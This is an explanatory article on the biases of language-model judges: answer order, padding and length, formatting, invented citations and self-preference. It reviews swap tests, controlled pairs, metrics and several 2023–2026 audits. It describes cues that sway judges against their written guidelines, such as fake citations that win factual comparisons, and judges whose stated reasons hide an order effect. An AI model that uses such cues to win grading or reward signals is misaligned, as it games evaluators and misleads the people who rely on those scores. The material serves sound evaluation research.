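# Biases of language-model judges as unwritten grading criteria

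## How a language-model judge works and how an unwritten criterion is detected

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to grade other models' answers. It reads a question, one or two answers and a written guideline, then returns a score or names the better answer. Researchers began using the method because human graders are slow and expensive, and many tasks people give chat assistants, such as writing a travel blog post, have no answer key for a program to check against. Judges now rank models on public benchmarks, and developers use the judges' verdicts as a reward signal when training new models.

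Much later work follows the form that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared the verdicts of GPT-4 and two other models with human votes from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, for which 58 expert-level annotators compared the answers of six models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. The experiments also showed that some verdicts depended on which answer the judge read first and on how much padding an answer contained. Later work found that verdicts can also depend on formatting, citations, a confident tone and whether the judge wrote the answer itself. Grading guidelines rarely include any of these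 as criteria, and some explicitly exclude them.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the judge's input as P = (I, Q, R), where I is an instruction, Q a question and R a response to grade. When the judge compares two responses, the input is P = (I, Q, R1, R2). The verdict is the model's output, y = LLM(P). The guideline is part of I, usually as a few sentences of ordinary prose.

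In pairwise grading, the judge chooses the better of two answers. The default pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. It lists six factors to consider, which are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants influence the decision. The question and the two answers come last, with markers at the start and end of each answer. The judge must write a short explanation and then print a code for A, B or a tie.

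In single-answer grading, the judge receives one answer, writes an explanation, and then rates the answer from 1 to 10. The prompt lists the same six factors. It leaves out the warnings about order and names because there is nothing to compare, but it also leaves out the warning about length, which could still apply. Researchers can compare two systems by comparing their scores. This takes far fewer judgments when there are many systems. Comparing ten systems in pairs takes 45 comparisons per question, while grading them singly takes ten scores. Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to change more than pairwise results if somebody replaces the judge model.

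Zheng and colleagues add a third format for mathematics, in which the prompt also contains a reference solution and the only criteria are correctness and helpfulness. They had found that the answers being judged could mislead GPT-4. In one case it accepted a wrong total for a bookshop bill, although it calculated the total correctly when asked separately. Such errors are unrelated to style, and they complicate some of the tests described below.

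Other guidelines are narrower or less detailed. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ask the judge only to pick the factually correct output. Their standard prompt forbids explanations and ties, and it already includes a general request to avoid bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, starts from a minimal prompt that asks for a verdict with reasons. Only some of the variants he tests include a rubric of five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Even in those variants, the judge reports its verdict in a separate field; the five scores are not added up, and the verdict may not match them.

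Zheng and colleagues list their six factors without weights, so the judge model weighs them internally. For example, it has no instruction on how to choose between an accurate but dull answer and a lively but careless one.

Judges' written explanations are a poor guide to how they reached their verdicts. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compares two answers about business etiquette in Japan and prefers the one shown first, calling it more detailed and saying it covers more topics. When the order is swapped, GPT-4 prefers the other answer for the same stated reasons. Both times, it cites criteria from the guideline and doesn't mention order. In cases from Ye and colleagues, some judges openly credited an answer for its fake citation, but judges that gave an answer a higher mark after being told it was a revised version never mentioned the revision. Auditors therefore have to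 infer what a judge responds to from changes in its verdicts.

### Unwritten criteria: tie-breaking and overriding

A cue is a feature of an answer or its presentation that can change a judge's verdict even though it is irrelevant to the written criteria. A cue that changes verdicts systematically acts as an unwritten criterion. A judge that returns different verdicts on two identical runs is noisy, but it has an unwritten criterion only if the changes tend to go in the same direction.

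Whether a feature counts as a cue depends on the guideline. Under the six-factor prompt, a longer answer that explains more earns legitimate credit for depth and level of detail, and only padding falls outside the guideline. Under the prompt of Yin and colleagues, which asks only about factual correctness, even useful extra detail should earn no credit. Under a bare prompt such as Soumik's baseline, a judge that prefers headings and bullet points disobeys no instruction, and its preference is unwritten mainly because the prompt specifies so little.

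A cue can break ties or, more seriously, override the guideline. It breaks a tie when it decides between answers that the guideline rates as equal or does not rank. For example, a judge may keep choosing an answer with headings and bullet points over one with the same sentences in plain paragraphs. A cue overrides the guideline when it makes the judge prefer the answer that is worse under the guideline. Yin and colleagues use the question of what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. The competing answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die. A judge told to pick the factually correct output overrides its guideline if it picks the second answer because of the citation.

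A cue that only breaks ties can still do harm. Leading models often give answers of similar quality, so the cue can determine which model ranks higher even when every verdict is consistent with the guideline. Training on these verdicts would also reward the cue whenever the answers are equal in content. A cue that overrides the guideline is a more serious problem, and showing that this happens requires separate evidence.

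Ye and colleagues found their judges less steady on preference data, where the two answers tend to be close in quality, than on questions with factual answers. They suggest that a cue is less likely to change the verdict when the gap in quality is wide. That is plausible, but they tested different cues on the two kinds of data, so their comparison can't confirm it. The cues included length and emotional tone on the factual questions, and order, fake citations and claims about majority opinion on the preference data.

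### A simple model of a verdict

A logistic model makes the distinction concrete. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no judge computes anything so tidy.

log-odds of preferring A = Σ (weight × difference) over the written criteria + Σ (weight × difference) over the cues

A difference is positive when A has more of the feature than B and negative when B has more. If z is the log-odds that the judge prefers A, the probability that it prefers A is P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

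If A is one unit more accurate than B, accuracy has a weight of 1.0, and the answers are otherwise alike, then the log-odds are z = 1.0 and P(A) = 0.73. If B is also one unit better in formatting, which has a weight of 0.8, z falls to 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and P(A) falls to 0.55. If the answers are equally accurate and B still has the better formatting, z = −0.8 and P(A) = 0.31.

In the last case, formatting acts as a tie-breaker, and the better-formatted answer wins about seven comparisons in ten. In the middle case, formatting sometimes overrides accuracy. The more accurate answer still wins with probability 0.55, but formatting alone raises the number of wins for the less accurate answer from 27 to 45 in every 100 comparisons.

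The measured effect of a cue also depends on which pairs an auditor chooses. If the lead in accuracy were worth 4.0 instead of 1.0, the same formatting weight of 0.8 would lower P(A) only from 0.98 to 0.96. The same judge therefore looks almost unaffected by a cue when one answer in each pair is much better, and strongly affected when the answers are close.

In the model, order is a cue attached to the slot rather than the answer. If the first slot has a weight of 0.3 in the example with z = 0.2, P(A) is 0.62 when A comes first and 0.48 when it comes second. A judge that always reported the more likely winner would therefore choose A only when A came first.

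The model assumes that the weights add up, which may not be true of real judges. A judge could, for instance, consider formatting only after finding two answers equally accurate. This judge and an additive one could make the same choices on pairs with identical content, and would differ only on pairs where the formatting favours the less accurate answer. Even a strong, consistent preference for a cue on equal-content pairs therefore does not show that a judge will sacrifice accuracy for that cue.

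### The swap test

In a swap test, the auditor submits a pair of answers in both orders and checks whether the judge picks the same answer each time. Zheng and colleagues deliberately built hard pairs for this test by asking GPT-3.5 the same question twice, which yields two answers of similar quality.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report two measures of order effects. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order of the answers is reversed. Position bias is |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is the share of verdicts that favor the answer in slot A. Each answer appears in that slot once, so differences in quality should cancel out, and a judge that ignores order and always names a winner scores zero.

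The flip rate and the position bias can differ. If a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and flips on 20 of them, always in favour of the slot shown first, that slot wins 120 of 200 verdicts and the position bias is 0.10. If ten flips favour each slot, the flip rate is still 20% but the bias is zero. Ties can also produce a bias figure when the judge has no preference for either slot. A judge that called a tie on a fifth of the pairs and split the rest evenly would have P(A) = 0.40 if ties stayed in the denominator, and so a bias of 0.10. Norman and colleagues report a position bias about as large as the flip rate for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Simple counting without ties would allow a bias of at most half the flip rate, so some detail such as the handling of ties must affect their figures.

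A verdict that flips when two answers swap places may have changed at random rather than because of the order. To separate the two causes, an auditor has to repeat the judgment in the same order and see how often the verdict still changes. The labels can also cause a flip, because answers that swap places usually swap the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" too. Zheng and colleagues tested this by renaming the assistants and found that one early judge, Claude-v1, was partly responding to the name.

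Soumik measures position bias on 50 pairs of identical answers. This removes every difference in quality, but it also makes a tie the obvious verdict. Zheng and colleagues observed that their judges always returned a tie for identical answers, even judges that were far from consistent on answers that were only similar. A position-bias score near zero on identical pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge is unbiased on ordinary pairs.

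A swap test cannot expose a cue that is part of the answer, such as formatting, because the cue moves with the answer to the other slot. Tests of such cues still need swapping to separate them from the effect of position. Soumik's original formatting pairs always put the Markdown version (with markup for headings, bullets and bold type) in slot A, so a preference for formatting would have looked the same as a preference for the first slot. He later added a mirrored copy of all 50 pairs and averaged over both orders.

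### Controlled pairs

A controlled pair is two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one cue. Writing these pairs by hand is slow, so auditors mostly use a language model to edit the answers. Ye and colleagues write the edited version of a response R as g(R). For cues outside the answer, such as a remark that 90% of people prefer the first response, they edit the instruction instead. The edit should preserve the answer's meaning and correctness but be noticeable enough for the test to work.

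Their main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the perturbation:

RR = (number of items with the same verdict before and after the edit) / (number of items)

They pair the robustness rate with a baseline for noise, the consistency rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees the unedited input again. If a judge had a robustness rate of 0.85 and a consistency rate of 0.90, it would have changed 15% of its verdicts after the edit but 10% with no edit. The cue would therefore account for about five percentage points, not the 15 a reader would assume without the baseline.

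The robustness rate doesn't show the direction of a bias, so a judge that penalizes citations and one that rewards them can receive the same value. The rate also depends on which answer receives the cue. If the cue makes the answer the judge already prefers more attractive to it, the verdict cannot change, and the item counts as robust.

Soumik's signed bias score does carry a direction:

b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers non-target)

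The target is the version with the cue, such as the longer or the Markdown version, and b runs from −1 to +1. If a judge chose the Markdown version in 60 of 100 pairs and the plain version in 20, and called 20 ties, b would be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The skew is the share of controlled pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the cue. With no ties, b = 2 × skew − 1, so a skew of 0.70 corresponds to a b of 0.40. A b of zero is ambiguous, because it can come from a judge that always calls a tie or from one that strongly favors the cue on some questions and strongly disfavors it on others.

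No edit changes only one thing. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. A judge that prefers the short version may be penalizing length or that particular filler. In 16 of the 50 cases the expanded version was shorter than the original, so he scores by actual length. He also adds 25 pairs in which the shorter version is a good answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge should prefer the longer version in these pairs because it is more complete. He stipulates that a tie is the right verdict on all the other pairs, but a guideline that rewards detail might well rank an expanded answer above a terse one, and headings may make a technical answer easier to use.

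Authorship is the hardest feature to control in this way. Zheng and colleagues point out that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Soumik tests self-preference with pairs of answers that two models wrote independently, and concedes that a judge may favour one model's answer because it is more accurate.

Yin and colleagues test for overriding directly. They take questions with a known right answer and, for three of their seven biases, add the cue to the wrong answer. The wrong answers get invented citations, emphatic certainty, or textbook formatting with equations and step headings, while the editing model makes the right answers casual, hesitant or unformatted. A judge that picks the wrong answer may therefore be rewarding the added cue or penalizing the changes to the right answer. It may also not know the right answer, or have been misled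 as GPT-4 was by the bookshop bill. Accuracy on the same questions without any cues would separate ignorance from bias, but Yin and colleagues don't report it. Their accuracy scores measure how often a judge picks the right answer despite the cues, so the shortfall from 100% is an upper limit on overriding.

### Regression on natural answers

The alternative to editing answers is to leave them as models wrote them, record the features of each pair, and estimate how each feature relates to the verdict. In a logistic regression, the outcome is the judge's choice and the inputs are differences between the two answers, such as length, number of headings and accuracy. The fitted coefficients correspond to the weights in the model above. Length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its rival's, are based on the same idea.

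The weakness of this method is that the regression may leave out some aspect of quality. Longer answers are often more complete, and if the regression contains no good measure of completeness, the coefficient on length will absorb its effect. Human votes can serve as a stand-in for quality, but raters may like bullet points too. The coefficient on bullet points then measures only how much more the judge likes them than people do, rather than how much the judge departs from the written guideline.

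Norman and colleagues use a simpler method related to regression, the Pearson correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict, with no control for quality. A positive correlation could reflect better answers that happen to be longer. A correlation near zero is also ambiguous, because favoring longer answers on some questions and penalizing padding on others would cancel out. Natural answers are still useful because they show how cues and quality occur together in the material that judges actually grade, whereas controlled pairs deliberately break that link.

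### Why agreement with human labels is not enough

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with human labels. A judge with high agreement could still easily be applying an unwritten criterion.

Most of the agreement comes from easy pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and human voters rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models being compared widened. In a hypothetical test set, four pairs out of five have a clear winner, and the judge matches the human label on 95% of them. On the remaining fifth, the judge ignores content and chooses the better-formatted answer, which matches the human choice half the time. Overall agreement is still 86%, even though the judge decided every close pair by formatting.

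The way researchers calculate agreement can also hide the effect of answer order. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time on first-turn answers, but this figure is based on 859 of 1,343 votes because it excludes ties. They count a pair as a tie if GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped, so the figure leaves out the verdicts that order decided.

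Human labels may also contain the cue. If voters favour confident answers, a judge that also favours them will match the votes better than one that follows only the guideline, so the unwritten criterion will raise its score. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which corrects for the matches expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa measures agreement better than the raw match rate does, but a shared preference raises it too.

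Repeatability does not show that a judge is unbiased, either. A judge that always chose slot A would be perfectly consistent from run to run, as Norman and colleagues observe, but would have the largest possible position bias.

### Four audits

Much of the evidence on current judges, and a good part of the history, comes from four audits with quite different designs. The table describes each one.

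| Audit | Judges | Material | How it tests for a cue | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 2024 (the CALM framework) | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12 biases, 150 to 500 samples each | A language model edits an answer or the instruction | Robustness rate, with a consistency rate as baseline |
| Soumik, April 2026 | Five, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 375 controlled pairs on length, order, formatting and authorship, plus two benchmarks | Versions with the same content; separately written answers for authorship | Signed bias score b |
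| Norman and colleagues, June 2026 | 21 from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Three benchmarks, about 541,000 judgments; tests for bias on MT-Bench only | Swap test; correlation of length with verdict | Flip rate, distance of P(A) from 0.5, correlation |
| Yin and colleagues, October 2026 | Three: Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B | Seven biases, 500 samples each | For three biases, cues added to wrong answers while right answers lose polish | Accuracy; consistency for order |

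The study by Ye and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced all six of its judges with newer models. The three audits from 2026 share more judges than they appear to in the table. All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, and so are two of the three that Yin and colleagues used. Where these audits report different results for the same model, a difference in model generation is unlikely to be the reason. The model may still have changed between audits, because Soumik ran his experiments between April and June 2025 and providers sometimes change the model behind a name without notice.

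Differences in procedure are a likelier source. Soumik's baseline prompt is minimal and allows ties, while Yin and colleagues require the judge to choose the factually correct answer and forbid ties. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it, to make the judges comparable, while Yin and colleagues left it at the default setting. The two groups' results for Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b may therefore come from the same models working in different ways.

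## Preference for the answer shown first or second

Answer order is the clearest case of an unwritten criterion. Whoever runs the evaluation decides which answer goes first, and that decision carries no information about the answers, so no guideline could sensibly give credit for it. If swapping two answers systematically changes the verdict, the judge has no good reason for the change. By contrast, a guideline could reasonably reward length or headings, since a longer answer may be more complete and headings may help a reader.

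### Early measurements

In an early and widely cited 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues had three models judge pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers to the MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%, although the prompt told them to ignore order. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. GPT-4 favoured the first answer on 30.0% of pairs and the second on 5.0%, while Claude-v1 favoured the first on 75.0% and never the second. Claude-v1 was partly responding to the name "Assistant A", so renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%, and most of its remaining inconsistent verdicts favoured the second answer.

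The size of the effect also depended on the type of question and the models being compared. Consistency was 86% on mathematics and coding questions but 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. On mathematics, consistent verdicts were often wrong.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Soumik's, extended the test to 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They used MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark for software development, and defined three metrics:

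- Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs of the same prompt that return the judge's most common verdict.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, which is one minus the flip rate.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. It runs from −1, if every pair flips towards the first slot, to +1, if every pair flips towards the second.

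The rescaled preference fairness score is the share of pairs that flip towards the second slot minus the share that flip towards the first. If p pairs flip towards the first slot and r towards the second, the raw score is r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p), which simplifies to r − p. A judge that flips on 20 of 100 pairs, 15 towards the first slot and five towards the second, has a rescaled score of −0.10.

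Most of the judges repeated their usual verdict more than 85% of the time when given the same prompt again, even at a temperature setting that lets outputs vary, so random variation cannot explain most of the flips. Gemini 1.5 Pro repeated its usual verdict 97% of the time on MT-Bench but was consistent across orders on only 62% of pairs. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent across orders, at 82%. GPT-4's figure is higher than its 65.0% in the earlier test, probably because Shi and colleagues compared each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and those answers differ more than two attempts by GPT-3.5.

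The direction of a judge's lean could change from one benchmark to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 for preference fairness on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 23% of DevBench pairs and scored 0.75, so nearly all its inconsistent judgments favored the second answer. The judges could call a tie on DevBench but not on MT-Bench, which may account for some of these shifts.

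Shi and colleagues found that position consistency depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers, and hardly at all on their length. Part of this result follows from how they define the gap. They use the distance from 0.5 of a model's win rate over the baseline, counting an inconsistent pair as half a win. If the judge's verdict flipped on every pair, the model would have a win rate of 0.5 and a gap of zero, however good its answers were. More generally, if a judge is consistent on a share c of pairs, the gap cannot exceed c/2. The LLaMA-13B comparison is better evidence because it does not depend on this formula, and it supports the same conclusion.

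### Recent judges and the limits of repeatability

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured the position bias of 21 judges as |P(A) − 0.5|. Bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. New and expensive models were not always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. The table lists the bias, flip rate and self-consistency of six judges. Self-consistency is the share of repeated runs that match the judge's majority verdict.

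| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.979 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.994 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.995 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the most repeatable judges in the study and also the most biased towards a position. Repeating the same prompts would not reveal this bias. Minimax M2.7 flips almost as often as Qwen but shows little preference for either position. Its self-consistency implies that two runs in the same order would disagree on about 11% of pairs, so noise may account for more than half of its flips.

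The exact bias values may be unreliable, because nine of the 17 judges with both a bias value and a flip rate have a bias above half their flip rate, which suggests that ties or a different scale affected the scores. The ranking of the judges is probably more trustworthy than the individual values.

Flips were more frequent on JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer but are hard to judge. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. A likely reason for the increase is that when a judge cannot tell which solution is correct, it treats the two answers as close in quality, and their order can decide the verdict.

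Small models can do much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Noise alone can't explain the last figure, because a judge that ignored order would be inconsistent at most two thirds of the time on average, even if it picked at random among A, B and a tie.

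### Why one audit finds almost no bias

Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five of his judges and calls it negligible. Norman and colleagues used a different scale. If a judge picks the answer shown first in 62.5% of its verdicts and never calls a tie, their measure gives 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125, while his gives 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. Putting the results on one scale therefore widens the disagreement. Taken at face value, their figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o would correspond to about 0.25 and 0.09 on his scale.

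The most likely explanation is that Soumik used pairs of identical answers, for which the obvious verdict is a tie, and a tie scores zero. His results on 400 ordinary MT-Bench pairs support this. He ran each judge with the answers in their original order, then in both orders, keeping only the wins on which the two orders agreed. A judge with no preference for either position should lose wins for first and second answers at similar rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's wins for the first answer fell from 214 to 180, but its wins for the second fell only from 174 to 166. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 212 to 184 for the first answer and from 171 to 165 for the second. Both models apparently favored the first answer, which the test with identical pairs had not shown.

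Part of the disagreement remains unexplained. The excess loss from the first slot is 26 pairs in 400 for Pro and 22 for Flash, far less than a score of 0.25 would suggest. The two models also appear similarly biased here, whereas Norman and colleagues found almost no bias in Pro and a great deal in Flash. They had switched off Flash's built-in reasoning but allowed Pro a small amount, which may have widened the gap.

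*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) also finds the effect on ordinary material. Four language models judged 8,000 pairs of dictionary definitions, some from published dictionaries and some written by the same four models. The judges preferred the first definition 65.7% of the time, and they also strongly preferred their own definitions. If each source appeared equally often in both slots and there were no ties, the 65.7% figure would be a position bias of 0.157 on the scale of Norman and colleagues, higher than that of all but one of their judges. Definitions of the same word are short and often hard to rank, so the quality-gap results would predict a strong effect.

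*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives weaker evidence from 29 questions. The answer shown first won the majority on 21 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (p = 0.024) and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini (p = 0.458). Only the GPT-4o-mini result is clearly above chance, but a difference of four questions is too small to show that one judge is more biased than the other.

### The swap procedure as a remedy

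The usual remedy applies the swap test to every comparison. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and call everything else a tie. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on ten questions, with these invented verdicts:

| Number of pairs | Winner when X is first | Winner when Y is first | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | X | X wins |
| 2 | Y | Y | Y wins |
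| 3 | X | Y | Tie |
| 1 | Y | X | Tie |

X would win seven of the ten comparisons if it always came first, and five if Y always came first. The swap procedure puts each model first equally often, so neither gains from being in the favoured position more often. It gives X four wins, Y two wins and four ties. Counting a tie as half a win, X scores six out of ten, the average of the two single-order results.

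The procedure does not recover the right verdict on the four tied pairs. X may have written the better answer on some of them, but the evaluation has lost that information. The losses fall mainly on close pairs, where verdicts matter most for comparing leading models. If the judge is strongly biased, few verdicts remain. In the 2023 test, the procedure would have turned about three quarters of Claude-v1's verdicts into ties. It also doubles the number of calls to the judge. For lists of three or more answers, Shi and colleagues rotate the order so that each answer appears once in every position, which takes as many calls as there are answers.

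Whether the extra ties do harm depends on the dataset. Soumik found that swapping raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, though only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant. Humans had called a tie on 24% of those pairs, while four of the five judges had done so on 3% to 4%, so additional ties had a fair chance of matching the human label. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Swapping lowered agreement on LLMBar for every judge, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 80.0% to 78.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

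Zheng and colleagues also describe judging each pair only once, in a random order, which takes less compute. Over many pairs, each model's answer appears first about half the time, so the overall comparison is fair. Any single verdict may still depend on the order, which matters if a developer uses individual verdicts to train a model.

Statistical models try to estimate the order effect and subtract it. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, assume that a judge's preference for an answer stays the same when the answers swap places, while the slot effect changes sign. Apart from a constant factor in their notation, this gives:

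preference = (L₁ + L₂) / 2 and slot effect = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds that the judge chooses X over Y when X comes first and second, respectively. If the judge chooses X 80% of the time in the first slot and 60% in the second, then L₁ = 1.39 and L₂ = 0.41. The preference for X is their average, 0.90, which corresponds to choosing X 71% of the time with no slot effect. The slot effect is half their difference, 0.49. An auditor who tested only the order with X first could not tell how much of L₁ came from the slot.

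Zhang and colleagues also prove that forced choices hide ties. If ties aren't allowed, a 60:40 split could mean a mild preference or many ties with a few clear wins. Their method therefore needs labels that allow ties and cover both orders. *DIAL* (2026) likewise estimates the order effect within a model of paired comparisons, and carries the uncertainty into its estimate of human preferences.

The weak point of *BayesJudge* is that it assumes each judge has the same slot preference on every task. That preference can change direction between benchmarks, as it did for GPT-4, and between subjects. In the 2023 tests, inconsistent verdicts favoured the first slot in 60% of humanities pairs and the second in 4%. In mathematics, they favoured the first in 4% of pairs and the second in 10%. Correcting verdicts on one kind of task with an estimate from another could therefore make them worse.

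### Proposed causes

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias comes from either the training data or the models' left-to-right processing, but they tested neither idea. Left-to-right processing treats the answers unequally because the model can relate the second answer to the first as it reads, but not the reverse. This cannot by itself explain which position a model prefers, because the preference can change while the architecture stays the same. For example, adding three example judgments to the prompt shifted GPT-3.5's preference from the first answer to the second. The same examples raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%.

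Some of this preference may come from a more general tendency to choose options by their place in a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests judges that grade a single answer by choosing from a rubric's list of scores. The order of the scores affected the result in six judges on four datasets. The proposed remedy, similar to swapping answers, repeats the judgment with the scores rearranged so that each appears equally often in every position.

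Model size only partly explains the bias. Norman and colleagues found the strongest bias among small and cheap models, but GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.013, was less biased than the full GPT-5.4, at 0.083. They had also predicted that three models with built-in reasoning would score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. Since they suppressed or limited the reasoning of all three, the failed prediction is weak evidence about whether reasoning reduces the bias.

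The direct evidence on written reasoning is mixed. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's scores for the same pair in both orders. Leaving out the reasoning step always reduced the mean squared difference between the scores, even where it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so judging without written reasoning produced fewer extreme order effects but did not always reduce the average effect. Soumik combined swapping with a prompt that asked for a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Compared with swapping alone, ties fell from 131 to 50 of 400 pairs for Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 51 to 65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 67 to 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's improvement is partly a change in how readily it called ties, because 98 of its 400 baseline verdicts,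 made without swapping, were already ties.

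## Preference for longer answers

Making an answer longer usually changes its content, whereas swapping the order of two answers does not. Suppose somebody asks how to treat a minor burn. A 40-word reply might be to cool the burn under running water and cover it. A 120-word reply might add when to see a doctor, which deserves credit under any guideline that mentions helpfulness or depth, or it might repeat the same advice three times, which deserves none. A judge that follows the guideline prefers the longer reply only in the first case, while a judge that prefers it in both is rewarding length. A raw correlation between length and verdict cannot distinguish these judges if most of the long answers are more complete.

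Auditors have tried to separate length from quality by padding an answer without adding information, pairing a short correct answer with a long wrong one, or estimating the effect of length statistically and subtracting it.

### The repetitive-list test

In a 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 MT-Bench answers that each contained a numbered list. They asked GPT-4 to rephrase the list without adding anything new, then inserted the rephrased items before the original ones, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

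All three judges had always rated identical answers as a tie, but two of them treated repetition as an improvement when it was rephrased. These judges are now long out of date, and the padding in the test was unusually crude. A judge that detects a repeated list may still reward less obvious filler.

### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik used subtler padding, with expanded versions that elaborate on the original instead of repeating it. His 50 pairs cover mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. The table shows his signed bias score b, which is positive when a judge prefers the longer version. It also shows the judges' results on his truncated pairs and the correlations that Norman and colleagues report for the same five models.

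| Judge | Padded pairs, minimal prompt (b) | Padded pairs, rubric and reasoning, both orders (b) | Truncated pairs, share correct | Correlation of length with verdict, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.88 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 1.00 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.96 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 1.00 | 0.0035 |

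With the minimal prompt, Llama chose the longer version 22 more times than the shorter one in 50 pairs, while Claude chose the shorter version six more times. The margin of error on these differences is up to about 14 pairs either way, depending on the number of ties. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers, Flash probably did, and the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference. Soumik claims in one summary that all the models preferred concise answers, but his own table contradicts this. The claim is probably left over from an earlier version that scored verdicts by slot instead of by actual length.

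Part of these scores could come from answer order. The longer version was in slot A in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always chose slot A would score (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36 regardless of length. Real judges favour one slot much less strongly. Even if Flash chose slot A 62.5% of the time, as Norman and colleagues' figures would suggest, this would add only about 0.09 to its score. Soumik also ran the pairs in both orders with a prompt that asked for a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Llama and both Gemini models still favoured the longer version, and order cannot explain those results.

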